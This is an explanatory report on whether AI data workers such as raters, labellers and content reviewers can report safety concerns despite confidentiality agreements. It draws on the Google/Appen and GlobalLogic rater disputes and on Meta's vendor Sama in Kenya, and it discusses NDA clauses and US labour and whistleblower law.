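# Should data workers be able to report safety concerns despite confidentiality agreements?

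## What data workers see, what they sign and how whistleblower law works

Data workers label, write, rate, transcribe or review the material that companies use to train, test and moderate AI systems. Few work directly for the company whose model they help to build. They usually have a contract with a supplier, which comes with a confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA) that forbids them to disclose what they learn through the work. Some of what they learn is relevant to the safety of products that the public uses every day.

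Whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation. Legislators wrote much of it for employees who discover that their employer is breaking the law. Data workers often fit that description poorly. They may be freelancers, the company at fault may be their client's client, and what they report may be dangerous but legal.

### What the work brings to light

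In labelling, the simplest kind of data work, a worker attaches a tag to an image, a recording or a passage of text. The developer, the company that builds the model, then trains it on many thousands of these tagged examples. The material can be harrowing. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a composite case in which a worker opens a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages that people had sent to a suicide crisis hotline. The paper focuses on the harm to the worker, but the labeller in such a case also learns that the developer is using what people wrote in a crisis, perhaps without their consent. Labellers and moderators also come across material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child abuse.

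Other workers write and judge text. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 of them in depth. Nearly all helped to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, by writing prompts or grading answers. Some flagged violent content, factual errors or breaches of health and safety rules. Graders see both the bad answers and the instructions for grading them. Suppose a supplier tells its graders to fail any medical answer that omits a warning, then days later tells them to pass such answers. The graders would be among the few people outside the supplier and the AI developer it works for who knew that the standard had dropped.

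Red teaming means attacking a model with hostile prompts to find out where its safeguards fail. Qian and colleagues list it among the tasks that companies now give to crowdworkers, people who take small jobs on an online platform. Silva points out in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that workers also test chatbots after release, checking that they give accurate information and do not produce content such as instructions for self-harm. If a tester gets a model to produce usable instructions for violence, the output proves that the model has a defect but is unsafe to publish.

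Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. These reviewers can see whether a company handles private data as carefully as its customers assume.

Data workers have very different backgrounds. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes underpaid Kenyans who supply the labour behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Their backgrounds matter for reporting because a chemist who rates chemistry answers can judge a hazard that another rater could only suspect.

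When a developer assures the public that people have reviewed its model's answers, data workers also know how careful that review was. At Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, an on-screen timer runs while people work, and on some projects those who exceed the allotted time earn nothing for the task. One worker told AlgorithmWatch that they had spent two hours on a document, could not find the last error the system had flagged, and faced getting no pay. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that content moderators often review up to 1,000 videos in a shift, with seconds for each. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the conditions of data work in the United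 States.

Data workers see only a small part of a project, though. Outlier hides its clients behind code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and one language specialist told AlgorithmWatch that workers aren't even allowed to discuss who they suspect the clients are. Qian and colleagues note that crowdwork platforms give workers little context and few ways to send comments to the person who designed a task. So a rater can know that an answer is dangerous without knowing whose model produced it or whether another team also caught the fault. A dangerous answer is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, since testers are supposed to provoke such answers. Workers have a stronger case for reporting when a company leaves a known fault in place or records a check as done when nobody had time to do it.

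### Developer, vendor, worker

A vendor, the firm or platform that supplies the data work, stands between the developer and the worker. Silva counted at least 30 vendors used by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in research for the organisation SOMO. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva used public sources, so the real number is probably higher. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used for their models.

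Vendors come in two main forms. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, Appen and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service to a client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI draw on large pools of remote workers, who are usually independent contractors paid by the task or project. A statute that protects only employees might cover a moderator on an outsourcing firm's payroll, but only against that firm. It would not protect a freelancer on a platform. It might not apply to the developer in either case, and both Google and Meta have denied in court that they employ their vendors' workers.

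The contracts are drafted to avoid making the company the worker's employer. HumanSignal's *Contractor Terms of Use*, which govern freelancers on an annotation platform, require each worker to agree that the tasks are "outside the usual course of Company's business", a phrase that echoes California's legal test for telling contractors from employees. Apple's *Confidentiality and Intellectual Property Agreement* (2026) applies to contingent workers in general, including those whom a vendor employs and assigns to Apple. It binds them to secrecy directly with Apple, but provides that nothing in it makes Apple their employer or joint employer, which leaves an employer's duties with the vendor.

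Managers at vendors that depend heavily on one client also have a financial reason not to tell that client about a rater's worries about its model. Silva found that a single client can account for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. In 2024 Google announced that it was ending its contract with Appen, which had provided roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and Appen shed at least 100 direct employees.

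Retaliation is also hard to prove in this kind of work. It includes removal from a project, blacklisting or a lawsuit, as well as dismissal. Sometimes the order of events is clear enough to attract attention, as when raters working on Google's AI products lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions. But Outlier's workers dread what they call the "Empty Queue", days when the platform has no tasks for them. A freelancer who reports a problem and then finds the queue empty cannot easily tell whether the platform is punishing them or just has little work that week.

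### What the agreements forbid

Clients want secrecy, so vendors require it of their workers. According to promotional material that Silva examined, Amazon checks the cybersecurity of data-work vendors on its cloud marketplace and whether their employees sign NDAs. Silva found no indication that Amazon also checks how vendors treat those employees.

Confidentiality agreements are not easy to obtain, even for the people who signed them. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained two for *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*. Five data workers in Kenya and Nigeria, all members of the research team, used the European Union's data protection regulation to demand the personal data that their vendors held on them. Two of the five had worked for Sama, which responded with copies of their NDAs. It had not given them copies when it hired them.

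These NDAs define confidential information to include employee information and anything related to the company's operations. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that a worker could not disclose even working hours, tasks or performance standards. Safety reports would often be about performance standards. The duty lasts for five years after the contract ends. The company may claim money and ask a court for an injunction, an order to keep silent. One worker's copy first arrived without its second page, which held clauses 4 to 11, including the five-year term and the injunction clause. The study mentions no exception for reports to authorities, but it discusses only three of the seventeen clauses in detail, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

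HumanSignal requires its freelancers to hold task content, work product and company materials "in the strictest confidence" and not to disclose them to anyone without written permission. The terms set no end date for this duty. A worker who breaks them risks losing payment and access to the platform, may face an injunction, and must cover the company's losses and legal costs if a claim arises from the breach. Most disputes go to confidential private arbitration. Apple's agreement lasts until the information becomes public by lawful means, and it allows Apple to end the assignment and to seek an injunction without posting a bond.

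Both of these agreements allow workers to report to government. Under HumanSignal's exception, the simpler of the two, workers may communicate with any "federal, state or local governmental agency or commission" and hand over documents without notifying the company. The exception applies even if no one has broken the law. It may not cover reports to a member of Congress, who is not obviously an agency. It also may not cover a freelancer in Nairobi or Manila who reports to a local regulator, because that regulator may not count as "federal, state or local" in a contract under Californian law.

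Apple's exception generously covers both unlawful acts and "any other conduct You have reason to believe is inappropriate", and it lets workers complain to US agencies without notifying Apple. But an awkwardly drafted proviso appears to withdraw protection from any "unnecessary disclosure" of confidential information to third parties. Workers therefore have to guess how much evidence is necessary, and they risk losing protection if they disclose too much.

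The two documents also repeat an immunity from the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal statute of 2016. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer's grading instructions could well qualify. Under the Act, nobody, whether employee or contractor, is liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not protect a worker who reports a lawful but dangerous product or who talks to a journalist. As worded, it also covers only claims under trade-secret law, not claims for breach of contract, so it does not settle whether a court would enforce the contract against someone who reported a danger.

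The everyday rules platforms give workers are blunter. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid naming a customer, sharing project information with third parties or even other contributors, and discussing projects outside approved channels. They also forbid keeping any records of project material outside the company's systems, so a worker who obeys them will have no evidence to show an investigator. Workers must promptly report security breaches on the platform, but the guidelines include no equivalent instruction about a dangerous model. They also include no exception for reports to authorities, although separate terms of use apply as well. Making "false or frivolous" reports through the support channels is itself a breach of the guidelines.

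Mercor, a platform that supplies data workers to AI companies, lets contractors talk publicly about its interviews, onboarding and management, but forbids them from ever discussing its clients or their work. Contractors can therefore complain about Mercor but can't disclose what a safety report would need to cover.

### What workers believe they signed

How much a confidentiality agreement deters workers depends on what they think is in it, and many have no copy to check. The fullest account of this is *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), for which the labour rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. The interviews took place between August and October 2024, according to Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, and 42 of the interviewees worked for outsourcing firms under contract to Meta.

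Many more people declined to speak to Equidem. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, who work with the organisation, later reported that 75 of the 105 workers it approached in Colombia refused, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers and union leaders told them NDAs were the reason. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described workers who arrive "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". A young Kenyan labeller, on work subcontracted by Meta and OpenAI, said he could tell his family nothing and had kept everything "bottled inside". In Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation*, a Colombian moderator reported having nightmares about the content and fearing that mentioning it in therapy would breach the NDA.

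The explanation for the refusals comes from organisers who campaign against NDAs, not from the people who refused, some of whom may have been busy or wary of strangers. Equidem was also asking about trauma, pay and working conditions. Nobody has counted how many safety reports NDAs have prevented, and the number can't be worked out from these interviews. But the interviews make it hard to dispute that some workers read their NDA as forbidding conversations that hardly any company would go to court over. Workers who are afraid to talk to a therapist are unlikely to rely on an exception in paragraph D to write to a regulator.

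### Four questions to put to any protection

A protected report is a disclosure for which the law forbids punishment. Whether a disclosure qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it, and failing any one of these tests is enough to lose the protection. A fourth question is what effect the confidentiality agreement has. The same four questions apply to every law, company policy and contract that might help a data worker.

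A whistleblower law may cover only employees, or it may also cover agency staff, freelancers and the employees of suppliers. For most data workers, this determines whether the law protects them before any other question about it arises.

Some whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. These laws suit AI poorly, because a chatbot may give lethal advice without anyone having committed an identifiable offence. Some US laws also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule. Protection can also depend on what the person reporting believed. Under a reasonable-belief test, a person who had good grounds for a report stays protected even if it turns out to be mistaken. Data workers need such a test more than most, because they see only part of the process and cannot check the rest.

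Data workers could report a concern internally, externally or to the public. An internal report goes to someone at the vendor or the developer. The vendor is easier to reach, but only the developer can fix the model, and a worker on a project called Jellyfish Rubrics may not know who the developer is. An external report goes to a public authority such as a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. Public disclosure means giving the information to the press or directly to the public. Not all laws protect it, and those that do tend to attach more conditions to it than to other reports.

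A whistleblower law can void a contract clause that stops workers from reporting concerns, or leave the clause in place but bar the company from using it against a worker who makes a protected report. It can also forbid companies to write such clauses, which would do more for workers who are afraid to report because of what the agreement says. If the law doesn't address these agreements, workers are left to find out in court whether the clause can be enforced against them.

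Even four good answers may not be enough, because a right to report, protection from retaliation and a working channel are separate things. HumanSignal's terms allow a freelancer to take documents to a government agency, but they also allow the company to close that freelancer's account at any time, with or without cause, so the contract itself gives the worker no security after reporting. A working channel also needs someone with the power and expertise to investigate. Scale AI told the news agency AFP (2025) that it offers workers an anonymous support hotline, mental-health resources and the freedom to break off a disturbing task. Those measures address workers' distress, but the hotline would need a route to the people responsible for the model before it could do anything about a dangerous answer.

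People disagree mainly about how much a worker should be free to disclose, and how widely. Confidentiality in data work has legitimate purposes, because reviewers handle other people's private conversations, testers hold prompts that defeat safeguards, and developers have a fair claim to keep their methods from competitors. A confidential report to an authority leaves nearly all of this protected, but publication may not. The evidence behind Cox's article on the people who read ChatGPT conversations included real prompts, the material whose privacy was in question. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee argue that when NDAs silence the people who train AI systems, the public loses knowledge it needs to govern those systems, and they would limit such agreements to proprietary data. Their argument is strongest where no competent authority exists, or where the authority does not act on the reports it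 receives.

A data worker may have good grounds to believe that a model, or the way a company checks it, puts people in danger. The first and narrower question is whether that worker should be able to give the evidence in confidence to an authority able to act on it, without losing work or being sued over the confidentiality agreement. A legislature could allow this without giving the worker a general right to go to the press.

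## Google's raters who warned Congress about its chatbot

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the vendor Appen, sent a letter for a Senate subcommittee hearing on rules for artificial intelligence. He and his colleagues graded results from Google Search and Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. Appen had dismissed him and five others by the end of the month. It took them back in June, after their union went to the federal labour board.

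### The letter and the dismissals at Appen

The letter was about working conditions, and its safety warning followed from them. Stackhouse explained the connection in a statement that his union, the Alphabet Workers Union, published later that year. An automated system could lock raters out of paid work for days or weeks if they took too long. They could hand back tasks that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also get them locked out. Most therefore rated as accurately as they could before the time ran out, which Stackhouse said left "dangerous gaps that could misinform or mislead users". He said he had turned to Congress because Google would not discuss the conditions or the quality of the product with its raters.

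Bloomberg's reporters interviewed workers at Appen and at Accenture, another Google contractor, that summer. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarised the findings, including that raters sometimes had as little as three minutes for an answer. Some of the material was medical, and Fortune (2023), which carried the Bloomberg report, described an example in the raters' instructions about finding the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

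Google disputed how much this mattered. It told the reporters that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were far from the only way it promoted accuracy. It added that some of the raters who worried about accuracy may have been assigned to judge tone or presentation.

Appen had sent the dismissal notices on 31 May. Michelle Curtis, one of the six, said in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) that Appen fired them by email and blamed "business conditions", while it was recruiting and giving their colleagues extra hours. Minutes before the notices, the raters had received a copy of an unsigned non-disclosure agreement, according to the union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). Whatever the agreement's legal force, its timing makes it easy to read as a warning to keep quiet.

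On 14 June the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law in most private companies. It named Google and Appen as joint employers and alleged that the raters had been dismissed for organising, ordered not to discuss the dismissals publicly, and threatened with lower wages if they unionised. Nine days later Appen told the six raters that they would be reinstated with back pay.

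No judge or board member had ruled on the dismissals by then. The agency's docket still listed NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023) as open in February 2025. A second case, NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as joint employers* (2024), over the companies' allegedly coercive rules, was also open then. The six got their jobs back quickly, but without a decision that other raters could rely on, and it remained unresolved whether Google itself was responsible.

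The jobs did not last long. Google dropped Appen as a supplier in early 2024 and ended all of Appen's projects on 19 March, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. Google described this as part of a wider review of its suppliers, and there is no evidence that the raters' campaign caused it. Still, an order to reinstate a worker at a vendor does little good once the client has taken its work elsewhere.

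In September 2023, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led colleagues in a letter to nine companies, including Google, demanding answers about underpaid and overworked data workers, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023). Legislators can ask such questions in public, but they cannot inspect a chatbot or order a company to fix it on their own.

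### The dispute at GlobalLogic

Raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary and another Google vendor, made more specific complaints about quality. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recount two that had first come out in the media. According to the first, Google used to encourage raters who lacked the "critical expertise" for a specialised answer not to approve it, and to pass it to someone who knew the subject. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. The second came from Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater with the senior grade of "super rater". He told the media outlet More Perfect Union that managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini, Google's own AI, and move on instead of spending an hour on research.

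The dispute that reached the labour board was about pay. In January 2025 Ricardo Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's social channels to send a survey on pay and conditions to about 1,800 colleagues. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that two weeks later the company banned the use of those channels during working hours. In a recorded meeting, a manager told raters they could still chat about films, food and pets, but that money and days off weren't appropriate to share with everyone.

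The next day, Levario sent a whistleblower complaint through an internal channel to the parent company, Hitachi. GlobalLogic's own head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario had been fired. The stated reason was a breach of the new policy, according to Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. Hitachi may have had good reasons for referring the complaint to its subsidiary, but a worker who complains to the parent company is usually trying to keep the subsidiary from handling it.

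Two more workers were then dismissed. Michael Bailey had recorded a disciplinary meeting and shared the audio in a private chat for union members, where a manager found it. The other worker had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union. Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, although it expected them to be 97 per cent accurate. That restriction matters for safety as well as organising, because asking a colleague is one of the few ways to check a doubtful judgement.

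Many more people lost work without being individually accused of anything. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds in the first months of 2025. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products, including Lauzon, lost their jobs without warning in August. Workers alleged that the cuts were part of an effort to silence protest. That is hard to establish because a layoff this large would have removed both critics and uncritical colleagues.

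GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their conditions. It told Eidelson that it also audits suppliers against its code of conduct.

The union filed its charge over Levario's dismissal on 18 February 2025 and amended it in May. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), which includes allegations of retaliation and coercive rules, was still open in December 2025. President Trump had dismissed a board member in January, which left the board without enough members to decide cases for much of 2025, though regional staff could still investigate.

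### When labour law covers a safety warning

Both sets of charges rest on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 of the Act gives non-supervisory employees, whether or not they have a union, the right to discuss their pay and working conditions and to act together to improve them (Thompson Coburn, 2026). This is usually called protected concerted activity. "Concerted" means that the employee acts with colleagues or on their behalf, so a purely personal grievance doesn't count. Stackhouse wrote his letter with the help of fellow union members, so he had a strong case that it was concerted.

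The Act is broader than most whistleblower laws in that it has no list of approved recipients and can protect a complaint even if nobody has broken a law. The Supreme Court accepted in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that employees can seek better conditions through channels outside the workplace, including appeals to legislators. Raters can therefore take a complaint about their deadlines to colleagues, a newspaper or a senator.

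Workers' legal protection depends on what they speak about. In the 1953 case known as *Jefferson Standard*, television technicians in a contract dispute handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal, treating the leaflets as disloyalty to the employer rather than as part of a labour complaint.

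A rater's legal protection depends heavily on how they word the warning. "We get three minutes to check a drug dose, and we lose paid work if we overrun" is a complaint about working conditions, and the danger to patients is a reason to change them. "This chatbot gives bad medical advice" may matter more to the public, but on its own it looks much like the technicians' leaflet. Some of the most serious problems a rater could discover, such as a known fault that the developer has chosen not to fix, may have no connection with anyone's pay, deadlines or training.

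Freelancers have no protection under the Act, however they phrase the warning, because its definition of an employee excludes independent contractors. Congress added the exclusion in 1947, after the Supreme Court had let the board treat newspaper sellers as employees. It reasoned that people in business for themselves do not work under an employer's direction and so do not need a law about bargaining with one. That describes a plumber with many customers better than a rater whose platform sets the task, the price and the time limit. The board looks beyond the label in the contract to how much control the company has, but a freelancer would have to win that argument before anyone considered the dismissal. About a fifth of the American data workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed between April and July 2025 were independent contractors.

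The Act also excludes supervisors, which is why the third GlobalLogic worker's warning mattered. According to Fraizer, the company planned to have low-level team leaders oversee performance reviews. If they took on more supervisory duties, those leaders could lose their right to organise, and with it their protection for speaking up about deadlines.

Even employees who win get limited remedies. The board can order a company to change a policy or reinstate a worker with back pay, but Eidelson notes that it cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable. It is also unclear whether such an order could apply to Google. In January 2025 the board ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified the decision in April.

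### McLaren Macomb and the price of silence

A dismissed worker may be offered a severance agreement, which typically pays them to give up legal claims and keep quiet. The Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024) recounts how McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, offered such agreements in June 2020 directly to employees it was laying off, without involving their union. One clause barred them from discussing the agreement's terms with anyone, which would include other employees and the NLRB. Another banned statements that could harm the hospital, with no end date. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights* describes how the board found both clauses unlawful in 2023 because they tended to deter employees from using their rights. Offering an agreement with such clauses was enough to break the law, even if nobody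 signed.

The ruling would help a fired rater whose severance terms banned discussing time limits or training. It would help less if the rater wanted to reveal a dangerous chatbot answer, since it protects only Section 7 rights. It also applies to severance agreements, and does not by itself cancel the confidentiality agreement a rater accepted on joining. Employers can still write narrower clauses, for example to protect genuine trade secrets.

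McLaren Macomb still appears to stand in December 2026, but probably not for long. The board applied it in April in *Prime Communications*, mainly because it lacked the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*. An administrative law judge followed it again in May, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026). In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, which was expected to open the way to reversals, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked it to overrule the decision in the pending *Valley Radiology* case, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. The new majority overturned its first precedent in September, though that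 one concerned workers who lose their temper on picket lines, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. If the board overturns McLaren Macomb, employees will keep their rights under Section 7, but vendors will find it easier to pay them to stay silent when they leave.

### How much the raters knew

Raters had good evidence about their working conditions because they knew how long they had for each task, what the instructions required and when those changed. Later evidence supports Stackhouse on the time limits. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69 per cent of respondents had time targets for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Only 13 per cent of survey respondents said they were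 never assigned tasks without proper training.

A union and an advocacy group recruited the survey's 160 respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and the percentages are not reliable estimates for all American data workers. The respondents also worked for 28 vendors, not just Google's. But people at different companies made the same complaint about time two years after Stackhouse did, and they are unlikely to all be mistaken about their own deadlines.

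The raters were less reliable at judging whether a particular answer was wrong. A rater working for GlobalLogic through a staffing agency told the researchers that a model had recommended ginkgo, a herbal supplement, to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. The rater called this "completely false", but a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology concluded that ginkgo extract probably does help, although the evidence came only from hospital patients with schizophrenia. The rater still worried, reasonably, that people would treat themselves and put off seeing a doctor. But the example is a good argument for the old rule on expertise, because someone who doesn't know the field can reject a defensible answer as easily as approve a dangerous one.

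Raters also could not see how Google used their ratings, or whether an answer they had marked down ever reached the public. Google could have been averaging many scores, discarding hurried ones or relying on other checks. It said that ratings do not directly affect the output, but this does not rule out an indirect effect, and only Google had the records to show how large any indirect effect was.

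In May 2024, after the raters' warning, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results included advice to put glue on pizza. Google admitted that some of these summaries were odd or inaccurate. The errors support the raters' general view that Google was releasing unreliable products, but they do not show that rushed rating was to blame. Google pointed to other causes, such as its system treating satirical web pages as factual.

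The change to the expertise rule is the kind of information an investigator would have found most useful. A rater could say roughly when the rule changed and what the earlier instructions were. An authority with the power to demand documents could then have compared the two versions, asked Google who approved the change, and checked whether medical errors became more common afterwards. Raters couldn't have answered those questions themselves, but few people outside the companies would have known to ask them.

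## Meta's contract reviewers in Kenya

Google's raters took their complaints to a labour agency in their own country. When the worker and the developer are in different countries, it is less clear which country's law applies and whether the developer is bound by it. Sama, a vendor based in San Francisco, employed people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts and to label images and video for Meta's AI. One of its moderators, Daniel Motaung, went public in 2022, and his lawsuit has not yet reached trial. In 2026, Sama reviewers told Swedish journalists about intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months after that disclosure, Sama announced that it was laying off 1,108 people.

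### Motaung and the request for a gag order

Motaung, a South African, signed a contract with Sama in February 2019 to work in Nairobi for 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month. TIME gave his pay as $2.20 an hour and reported that the work left him with post-traumatic stress disorder. He led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to form a union, and Sama dismissed him the same year. Vota (2026) recounts in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that the dismissal letter accused him of putting Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. A judge may eventually have to choose between these explanations, but the letter is good evidence that managers were thinking about Facebook when they dismissed him.

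TIME first published his account in February 2022. It was mainly about pay, trauma and the treatment of organisers, but like the Google raters' letter, it also related indirectly to public safety. Moderators decide whether threats and incitement stay online, and they are likely to make worse decisions when they are in distress.

Motaung then sued Sama and Meta in a Nairobi labour court, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. Sama denies mistreating workers, and Facebook argues that it never employed him, as TIME reported. In June 2022 he spoke at a public event in London with Frances Haugen, who had leaked thousands of Facebook's internal documents the year before. At a hearing on 27 June, Sama's lawyer asked the judge to stop Motaung and his lawyers from discussing the case in public. Meta's lawyer supported the request and urged the judge to "crack the whip".

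The judge declined to impose an immediate order but invited the companies to bring contempt proceedings if they had evidence. More than 80 rights groups, activists and technology figures then signed an open letter against the request. Meta and Sama told TIME that they did not plan to file formal proceedings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The companies based their request on the sub judice rule, which limits public comment on a case before a court. Motaung's lawsuit had therefore given them a new argument for silencing him, one that did not require a confidentiality agreement. Haugen called the request "a double standard", and openDemocracy noted that Meta had brought no formal proceedings against her. The comparison is imperfect because she was not suing Meta, so she had no pending case to prejudice. But she also had far more public support, and she told the London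 audience that pursuing her would have been a public relations disaster for Meta.

### Whether Kenyan courts can try Meta

Meta asked the court to remove it from the case. It argued that its American and Irish companies did not reside or trade in Kenya, had no contract with Motaung, and could not have violated Kenya's constitution because it did not apply to them. Motaung replied that Meta had assigned and supervised his work and supplied the tools, and that it sold advertising and paid taxes in Kenya.

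In the first ruling, *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), Justice Jacob Gakeri of the Employment and Labour Relations Court found that Motaung should have obtained permission to serve papers on companies abroad, and was "not satisfied" that the court had yet assumed jurisdiction over Meta. But he refused to remove Meta from the case over a procedural fault and gave Motaung a chance to correct it. He thought it was too early to drop Meta because the court had not yet heard evidence about its dealings with Sama.

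A second lawsuit followed in March 2023, when Sama was giving up content moderation. About 185 moderators joined it. They challenged their redundancies and alleged blacklisting, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* (2024). Another judge refused to remove Meta from that case.

Meta appealed in both cases and lost. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), three Court of Appeal judges held that two questions of fact required a full hearing: whether Meta employed the moderators, and whether a virtual business operates in Kenya. Meta therefore has to defend itself, but no court has found that it employed or wronged the moderators.

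Kenya's High Court has said more about jurisdiction in an unrelated case. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. Gunmen killed one petitioner's father, a chemistry professor, after Facebook posts singled him out. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court held it could hear the case because Facebook operated a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed. That reasoning helps workers, but it depends on an operation that a client can close. According to Meta, Sama stopped the work three months after the petition arrived.

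Motaung is still waiting for a ruling, which the labour court postponed in February 2026, delaying the case again, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported, based on a letter to creditors, that Sama was winding down and selling its assets by November. A judgment against Sama alone may now be worth very little, so it matters a great deal whether Meta is also liable, which is still undecided.

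### What the smart-glasses reviewers saw

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses can record short videos and answer spoken questions about what the wearer is looking at. In late February 2026 the newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers at Sama were labelling some of this footage to help Meta's AI interpret images better. One worker described clips of people undressing or using the toilet (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The worker doubted that the people filmed knew about it.

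Others described footage of people having sex and of bank card details. "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," another told the Swedish reporters, according to Business Standard (2026). PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) noted that some felt unable to refuse such tasks.

Meta replied that its terms disclose human review, which it uses to improve the product, and that it filters the material first, for example by blurring faces. The workers said the blurring often failed, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. This was the most useful part of the disclosure because customers can read in the privacy notice that people may review recordings, but only someone inside the process can tell whether the blurring works. The reviewers could not know, however, how often it failed across all of Meta's contractors.

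Sama banned personal devices from the office to prevent leaks. The ban protected the people in the videos but left reviewers with little evidence for their claims. The two older Sama NDAs that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained covered anything related to the company's operations. If the glasses reviewers signed the same terms, they broke them by describing a typical clip to a journalist, even without identifying anyone.

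The published accounts disclosed very little that deserved protection, because they described the kinds of scenes the workers saw without identifying the people in them. An investigator would want more detail, such as the dates of particular clips and the settings of the blurring software, but could get it from Meta and Sama without asking a reviewer to secretly take anything out.

Regulators acted quickly once the story was public. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office called the report "concerning" and wrote to Meta to ask how it was complying with data protection law. Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. American customers sued Meta over its claim that the glasses were designed for privacy. By September their lawyers had amended the complaint to include bystanders whom the glasses had recorded, Fortune (2026)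 reported. The press coverage alerted regulators, as an official reporting channel is supposed to do, but it could not protect the sources' jobs.

### The end of the contract

Meta paused its work with Sama while it looked into the claims, then ended it. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work.

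The companies disagree about why. Meta told the BBC that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama defended its work and said nobody had notified it of any failure. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that the real reason was workers speaking out, and WeeTracker noted that Meta had not directly addressed the accusation.

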